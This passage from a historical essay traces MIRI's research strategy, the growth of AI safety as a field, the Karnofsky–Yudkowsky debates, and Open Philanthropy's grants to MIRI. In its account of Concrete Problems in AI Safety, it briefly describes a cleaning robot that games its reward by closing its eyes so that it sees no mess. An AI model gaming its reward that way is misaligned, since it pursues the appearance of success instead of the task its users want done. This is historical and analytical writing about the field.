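Muehlhauser said MIRI made this choice partly because technical problems attracted more able people than strategy questions did and gave MIRI more traction in universities. In the emails that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) published, he explained that "mathematicians" was shorthand for anyone who could invent new mathematics quickly. About as many computer scientists as mathematicians came to the workshops, along with slightly fewer formal philosophers. He was also talking to engineers who worked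 on safety-critical software and needed new mathematical results to show them what long-term AI safety might look like.

The problem MIRI most often gave these people was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when a proof system T can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that also uses T. It cannot check every future decision in advance, so it needs a general assurance that whatever T proves is true. If □P means "T can prove P", the agent needs T to prove

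□P → P

for every statement P that the successor might rely on. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. It states that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The agent can therefore trust the successor only about things it could prove for itself. It could build a successor with a weaker proof system and trust that, but then each generation would be weaker than the last.

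Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI saw this as a real, if minor, obstacle to AI. Yudkowsky said it might never arise in a working system. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", which meant other people could start working on how an agent reasons about itself. He had found it extremely difficult to isolate any other part of the problem that outsiders could work on.

Amodei thought this was the wrong thing to attempt. He said that if MIRI explained in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered, people were smart enough to do the rest. In MIRI's published summary (2014), he and Steinhardt both say that academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. In the meeting itself, Steinhardt conceded that Yudkowsky's method would draw more people, because it did most of the research for them and left them an easy paper to write. Yudkowsky thought that stating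 the Löbian obstacle had been about half the work.

In the January 2014 conversation with Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014), Muehlhauser described a drawback of crisp problems. He said the workshops had shown that it mattered whether researchers asked how an AI would use a result or treated the problem as an interesting puzzle. Those who treated it as a puzzle could work all day on something very close to MIRI's interests and produce nothing of value to MIRI. Crisp problems are easy to hand out because they need no background, but that also gives the people who take them no reason to learn it.

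Steinhardt advised MIRI to talk about the safety of autonomous systems, which people increasingly relied on, and to leave out its controversial claims about superintelligence. He suggested showing researchers a "next core difficulty" and preferably a way to measure progress on it. His own candidate was turning what people intuitively want from a system into a formal specification. Muehlhauser had already drafted a paper with a similar framing, but some people had worried that it would lead researchers to work on things of little value.

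### How the field grew

The first large test came in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies and for people worried about superintelligence. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people eventually signed it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it announced grants to 37 projects, many at universities.

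These researchers were still not cause-neutral, but they had money, respectable company and a description of the problem that fitted their own work, which is roughly what Karnofsky had said would be enough. However, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had also come out in 2014, and machine learning was improving quickly. Amodei had suggested in October that people would take the subject seriously once AI seemed close, so the conference does not show that the same approach would have worked in 2009.

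Amodei and Steinhardt then tried their own method in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they published with Christiano and three others in June 2016. The paper explained five problems mostly in plain English, with a cleaning robot as the running example. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. It may also knock over a vase because nobody told it not to. The paper suggested experiments for each problem and became one of the most cited in the field. That is good evidence that a clear description can be enough, though Amodei and his coauthors had also chosen problems that machine-learning researchers could study with their existing tools.

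In October 2013 Muehlhauser said there was almost nobody to engage with. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical questions. Many work at the companies that build the most capable systems, so the field differs considerably from the academic community Karnofsky had described. But he was right that many people outside Yudkowsky's circle would take up the subject.

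It is harder to say whether they have made progress on the problems that worried Yudkowsky. MIRI's leaders think that most researchers in the field work on other problems or assume the hardest ones away. If they are right, the field's growth does not refute him. But Amodei's complaint applies here too, because this judgement again depends on MIRI's own view of what the problem is.

MIRI has judged its own work almost as severely. Its mathematical programme had at least one clear success in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A reasoner that uses it can also come to trust its own future beliefs, which is close to what the Löbian obstacle prevents for proofs. Soares considered it serious progress on two or perhaps three of MIRI's main open problems. In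 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme with more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed".

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and it had found the public and officials more receptive than it expected. In October 2013 Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. He thought governments could not understand even nanotechnology, which he considered easier to explain. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get powerful people to back a safety concern, and Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously. They were closer to right about getting attention, but Yudkowsky's pessimism about useful action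 has so far been more accurate, since governments have not agreed to the halt that MIRI wants.

### What a donor can reasonably believe

Karnofsky's criticism of MIRI's supporters was separate from his criticism of its research. Many of them thought that concern for future people, which he shared, was a reason to give to MIRI instead of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a bed-net charity that GiveWell had recommended. In the emails, he explained his position with the example of a dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week doing whatever would help it most. He said he would probably tell the dentist to spend the week working as a dentist.

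Likewise, he thought a financial analyst with two hours a year to choose a charity should give to something they could understand. Someone who had studied the matter properly might rationally choose MIRI. But that required either knowing its staff well or making a serious effort to collect the best criticisms from people who knew about AI, not just reading Yudkowsky's essays.

Yudkowsky had thought Karnofsky meant that a person looking for the most lives saved per dollar today would happen upon the best charity for the far future, which he called wildly unreasonable. He said the best charity for the far future might not be MIRI, and its staff might never have heard of existential risk, but it was not AMF. He found Karnofsky's actual claim, about uninformed donors, "vastly more reasonable", but thought even an uninformed person should see that AMF was the wrong place to stop looking. Karnofsky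 himself expected the best opportunity to look more like MIRI than like AMF, but he did not know which one it was and thought AMF was better than a random guess.

The dentist could instead give money to somebody who knows Africa well. GiveWell's donors already did this when they followed its advice. So an uninformed donor needs some way to tell whose judgement to trust, but does not need to understand AI.

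Karnofsky thought the best guide was whether experts endorsed the argument. MIRI had been well known for years and its claims would be extremely important if true, so he counted its lack of impressive endorsements as evidence against it. The technical people he had met through GiveWell also thought its arguments were wrong. He compared Yudkowsky's essays to a get-rich-quick scheme, because what they recommend is incredibly exciting to an altruist and also benefits the person recommending it. A sensible reader can reject such a scheme without finding the flaw. Karnofsky thought self-deception was a more likely explanation than fraud, but said the result could be the same.

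Yudkowsky replied that the experts had mostly not examined the arguments. He separated three claims: an intelligence explosion is coming and will kill everyone if people get it wrong, the world is not on course to handle it, and MIRI's work is relevant. As far as he could tell, Karnofsky's experts mainly disputed the second, because they did not know why Friendly AI was hard. He also thought Karnofsky would care less about academic endorsements if he had seen more of academia.

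Muehlhauser thought that both of them were right. Outsiders have little time, he wrote, and have to rely on quick tests:

- Do accomplished academics in AI or technology forecasting seem to agree with MIRI?
- Do its researchers have normal credentials?
- Have even the most capable people managed to work out this kind of thing before?
- Does it submit its arguments to peer review?
- Does it know why qualified critics disagree, and does it answer them fairly?

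He thought the answer was mostly no to all five, so outsiders had little reason to believe Yudkowsky. Academics who saw the same answers did not bother to study the subject, so Yudkowsky had little reason to change his mind when they disagreed. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt about AI researchers who said human-level AI was 300 years away and then admitted they had read nothing about it. He thought MIRI could and must do better on the five tests. Karnofsky agreed, but said winning over outsiders would also teach MIRI things it had missed.

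He agreed with MIRI that general AI might arrive within 50 years. He was more doubtful that it would transform the world, given how such predictions had turned out before, but thought MIRI was right to explore the idea. He said MIRI was least convincing when it claimed to know exactly what the risks would be and which skills would be needed to deal with them. He wanted it to spend more effort on the broader claim that AI would be transformative. MIRI later retreated from its own research programmes, which suggests that he was right about the skills.

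Expert opinion has since moved a long way towards Yudkowsky on the danger. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By then they had seen much more capable systems, so they were not simply catching up with arguments they had ignored. Their support is also weak evidence on whether MIRI was a good place to give. Karnofsky's test protects people who know little, but it also delays their giving. A donor who had waited for endorsements like these would have missed the years when very few people were funding the work.

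### Astronomical stakes and tiny chances

The conversation of 16 January 2014 began with a misunderstanding. Karnofsky took "existential risk" to mean something that would kill everyone more or less at once. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser used the wider definition, which also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of unprecedented worldwide damage, because he thought nobody could reliably say which disasters would be permanent.

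Karnofsky blamed much of the bad reasoning he met on "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 essay in which Bostrom argues that people could one day settle so much of space that making this outcome more likely matters more than almost anything else. Supporters of MIRI kept citing it to him as proof that they should work directly on existential risk. Karnofsky objected that the essay doesn't cover whether anyone is already doing the work. In the summary that MIRI published, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed that this question was crucial, but were confident that the risks they cared about were neglected enough. Yudkowsky reread the essay and found no mistake in it, but said they might all now wish it had a caveat about what to fund. He already took existing funding into account himself. When MIRI's fundraiser did better than that of the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that teaches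 reasoning skills, he announced that the next dollar would do more good at the Center.

They also agreed, as the two sides had in 2012, that "even a tiny chance" was not a good reason to donate. Yudkowsky said he had asked people to stop making such arguments, and that he put the danger from AI above 50%.

They could not agree on what to do instead. The full transcript, MIRI's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential* (2014), has Karnofsky proposing that rival pictures of the world should get roughly equal influence if they seem equally plausible, even if one contains far bigger numbers. Yudkowsky answered with a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. The expected loss is

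$1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $10

so each ticket does ten times more harm than good. He feared that people who followed Karnofsky's rule would buy them all, because the harm was so unlikely. Karnofsky replied that he treated solid estimates differently from guesses. The odds of the ticket are known, so his rule would let the larger number win. That answers the example, but it leaves him without a clear way to handle a large risk whose odds nobody can measure.

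Karnofsky argued for ordinary charity on the grounds that people had improved the world mostly by doing good things without planning the far future. He added that richer and healthier societies had more people free to notice strange new dangers, and counted MIRI's existence as an example. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried that economic growth would speed up general AI research more than research on Friendly AI, because general AI research is easier to divide among many teams. They were much less sure of this than of their views on AI itself.

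Yudkowsky asked whether he and Karnofsky disagreed only because they pictured AI differently. Karnofsky thought that was possible, since he believed general AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. By the end of the emails, he guessed that MIRI was onto something important, and he wanted to investigate further. Muehlhauser predicted that after 1,000 hours of studying global catastrophic risks, Karnofsky would agree with MIRI that AI and engineered disease mattered more than asteroids, climate change or nuclear weapons.

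## What GiveWell and Open Philanthropy decided about funding MIRI

GiveWell had repeatedly declined to recommend MIRI, but by January 2014 Karnofsky was willing to fund work on the risks that worried MIRI. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky how much money he would need to control before trying to fund work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky answered "less than Good Ventures has". He called existential risks a great opportunity with "not nearly enough funding", and said that putting some resources into AI was "certainly on the table". His job was to offer a philanthropist a broad range of options, so he did not intend to put everything into the cause with the highest expected value.

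In the emails that Karnofsky and colleagues published, he guessed that MIRI was onto something important, but wrote that he did not know enough about Friendly AI to fund it over something he understood better. The technical friends he trusted most still thought MIRI was formulating the problem badly. Even so, he considered it "highly likely" that he would end up supporting MIRI or something at least as weird.

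Muehlhauser predicted that 1,000 hours of study would persuade Karnofsky of MIRI's ranking of the risks. This came true, although nobody seems to have recorded how long he studied. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had chosen biosecurity and AI as priorities, alongside other kinds of causes, such as farm animal welfare. But this was not an independent test of the prediction, because Beckstead and Muehlhauser had both joined Open Philanthropy by then.

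### How AI became a priority

GiveWell Labs began what it called a shallow investigation of AI risk in January 2014, the same month as the conversation with MIRI. Staff talked to a few AI researchers. In June Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to learn why so little work was being done on the problem. He thought researchers might have good reason to believe it could wait, but he guessed that they were neglecting something early work could help with. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project that summer. It paused the investigation when it heard about the conference planned for Puerto Rico in January 2015.

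After the conference Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he worried that he was too late, because other people had noticed the subject when he did. In 2015 Open Philanthropy examined the Future of Life Institute's request for research proposals and added about $1.2 million to Musk's donation. It then hired Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, to survey the field. Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner. In 2016 he argued publicly that the cause was an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority.

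### What Karnofsky said had changed his mind

Karnofsky gave his own account later that year in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He wrote that in 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important must have experts, and that since those experts did not endorse MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that the counterarguments related to his own distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him about colleagues who were uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, but who had no particular reason to reject them.

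The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before it came out and thought its message was much like MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving an AI goals that match what people value. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he noticed that no AI researcher was using his argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference was another major reason for the change. Reports from the meeting persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist, though he did not read the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom.

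His technical views had also changed. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made agents look easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it seem much harder to understand how a program reaches its answers. In 2012 he had thought both possibilities unlikely.

The conversations with MIRI play a smaller part in this account. Karnofsky linked to the January 2014 conversation as having changed his view of how MIRI's staff argued. He now thought that they made a positive case for fairly high probabilities, sometimes at least 1% or at least 10%, and did not rely on tiny chances of vast benefits. This changed his opinion of the staff more than his opinion of the danger. Open Philanthropy gave the conversations more credit when it explained its first grant to MIRI, writing that years of informal talks had contributed to its decision to investigate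 AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area.

Karnofsky also credited the wider effective altruism community, especially Carl Shulman, whose reasoning had impressed him. He shared a house with Beckstead and thought his changing social circle had played a minor part. He concluded that he should be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument, a test he had pressed on MIRI in the emails. He now thought that no academic field really had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

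### The 2016 review

Karnofsky had come to agree with MIRI that the danger was serious before his organisation decided what MIRI's research was worth. In June 2015 Soares, MIRI's new executive director, said that it had only three researchers and needed people more than money. A year later it was spending about $2 million a year. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no additional time on fundraising.

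Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so it arranged a more thorough review than usual. It asked MIRI to submit five of its best results from the previous 18 months and to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped with. All five results came from Agent Foundations, MIRI's theoretical programme on how a highly reliable agent should reason. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check, and one was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

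Four of the results were written up as papers. Each went to two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah). Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed these papers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after seeing a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the whole agenda might make advanced AI safer. The advisers then met for a day with Dewey, Karnofsky and Beckstead, who led the investigation.

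The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that reason about their own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers thought the five results were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more.

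Most of the advisers also did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk, and there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, so he may have understood something the others had missed.

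MIRI had predicted this reception, telling Open Philanthropy before the review that the reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. That may well have been true, but it meant that Open Philanthropy could learn very little from a bad review, and MIRI had no easier test to offer. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the methods it was already using, such as long conversations with MIRI and other researchers.

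Open Philanthropy decided against the largest grant it had considered, $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records a smaller award of $500,000 in August 2016. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest so far and would support it for the coming year, with a strong chance of renewal.

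Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. Its own assessment might be wrong, and if so, few other funders would step in. MIRI expected standard methods to fail catastrophically, and Open Philanthropy thought the field needed some people who looked for such failures. MIRI had also written about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some support for that. Part of the money compensated for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

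Open Philanthropy's reservations went beyond the research. It thought that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. MIRI had little contact with academia, and only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy wrote that a case could be made for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about what it expected to offer good academic groups in the same field, as the amount that would best signal its attitude.

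Individual staff members were more positive about MIRI than the official verdict was. In its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI could point donors to evaluations in which Dewey and Beckstead endorsed it as a good place to give.

### Three larger grants

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, and said that it would probably need a stronger case to keep paying after that. It increased the grant after 14 months. The general grants to MIRI were:

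| Awarded | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff chose a figure to signal qualified support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff aimed for about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | A committee combined its members' judgements |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | The same committee |

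According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason for the 2017 increase was a very positive review of the logical induction paper by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

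One enthusiastic reviewer is weak support for an increase of this size, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory for that reason alone. After considering all its advisers' views, it was still sceptical that the research was valuable. But it wrote that there was now a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

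Dewey had published an assessment of the agenda in July 2017. He doubted that it would do much to make advanced AI safe, and preferred the approach Christiano favoured, which was to train AI systems to reason and act as people would want. But he thought it was worth having some people work on MIRI's problems. His scepticism was therefore compatible with the larger grant, which Open Philanthropy made because there was a small chance that its advisers were wrong.

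MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted the favourable review to MIRI's supporters. MIRI added that Open Philanthropy might fund further growth if the extra spending seemed valuable enough and other donors still supplied at least half of the total.

After 2017, Open Philanthropy published much shorter explanations of its grants to MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, which covers the February 2019 grant, names the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator. Open Philanthropy used this committee to decide how much to give organisations connected with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's view of "the basic pros and cons" had changed little, but the committee's combined judgements determined the amount. The grant was for research, a summer fellowship, workshops and internships, and Open Philanthropy added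 to it that November.

Open Philanthropy repeated almost the same explanation for the $7.7 million grant of 2020, MIRI's largest up to that time. According to MIRI (2020), this grant and the rest of the 2019 grant together provided $4.38 million a year for two years, or about 60% of the budgets MIRI expected. The annual amount was nearly nine times that of 2016, and the share of MIRI's budget was more than the half that Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* puts the foundation's share at $6,243,750. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to supply the other $1.46 million, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders covered his part.

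Open Philanthropy did not describe a review like the 2016 one for either of these grants. There was also less to review, because MIRI had announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Ten months after the 2020 award, Soares admitted that this research had largely failed. The committee may have had good private reasons for its figures, but readers cannot tell from the grant pages what they were.

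Open Philanthropy gave MIRI smaller sums for particular projects. It recommended $150,000 for stipends that let programmers spend three to six months moving into AI safety, and it sent $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about advanced AI.

### Ties between the funder and the people it funded

Two of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had thought its strategy was bad since at least 2013. A third, Christiano, had collaborated with MIRI, which might have biased him in its favor. The outside academics' reviews are a partial check on possible bias in all three, and the academics were also mostly unimpressed by the papers. But Open Philanthropy had commissioned those reviews to help judge MIRI's progress, so its opinion that the agenda was not very relevant came mainly from its own staff and advisers.

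Muehlhauser was already working for Open Philanthropy when it made its first grant to MIRI, but the grant page attributes its judgements to Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. He became a grant investigator on other subjects. Longterm Wiki reproduces a page that names him as the investigator for a $550,688 grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on computing and AI progress.

Karnofsky's closest tie was to Amodei. When Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for the AI developer OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he married later that year. So Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, became its executive director's brother-in-law around the time of the larger MIRI grant. The relationship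 might have made Karnofsky more inclined to trust Amodei's low opinion of MIRI, but Open Philanthropy still increased its grants to MIRI.

Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025, so his job there could not have affected any of the four grants.

### After 2020

The 2020 grant appears to have been the last large one. The four general grants add up to $14,606,250. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated on 30 April 2026, gives Open Philanthropy's lifetime total as $15,925,143. That leaves about $1.3 million for everything else, including the smaller projects. MIRI lists Open Philanthropy as having donated in the past five years, so some money arrived after the spring of 2021, but it may have been the last of an earlier grant.

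It is less clear why the large grants stopped, though MIRI did need them less. In May 2021 it announced about $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists this investor first among its largest contributors, ahead of Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave several million more. MIRI (2024) reported that it had planned a fundraiser that year, its first since 2019, but still had just over two years of reserves.

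The two organisations had also come to disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) that he believed Open Philanthropy had badly misjudged how soon powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He asked readers to correct him before he wrote about it at length. His complaint about these forecasts does not establish why any particular grant ended.

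Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds AI safety, on a much larger scale than its grants to MIRI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) describes Redwood Research, a safety research group that Coefficient Giving also funds, as running on a $36 million grant.

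In December 2025, MIRI again asked the public for donations, hoping to raise $6 million for its newer work of warning people about superintelligent AI (MIRI, 2025). About 350 people gave $1.8 million, most of it in the last week of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, matched $1.6 million of that, and an anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million in January.

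Moskovitz then gave MIRI $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the new donations together roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant MIRI had received through Open Philanthropy, and those grants had been funded mostly by him and Tuna. But MIRI credits this gift to Moskovitz, not to Coefficient Giving, and its main work was no longer the kind of research that the reviewers had doubted in 2016.
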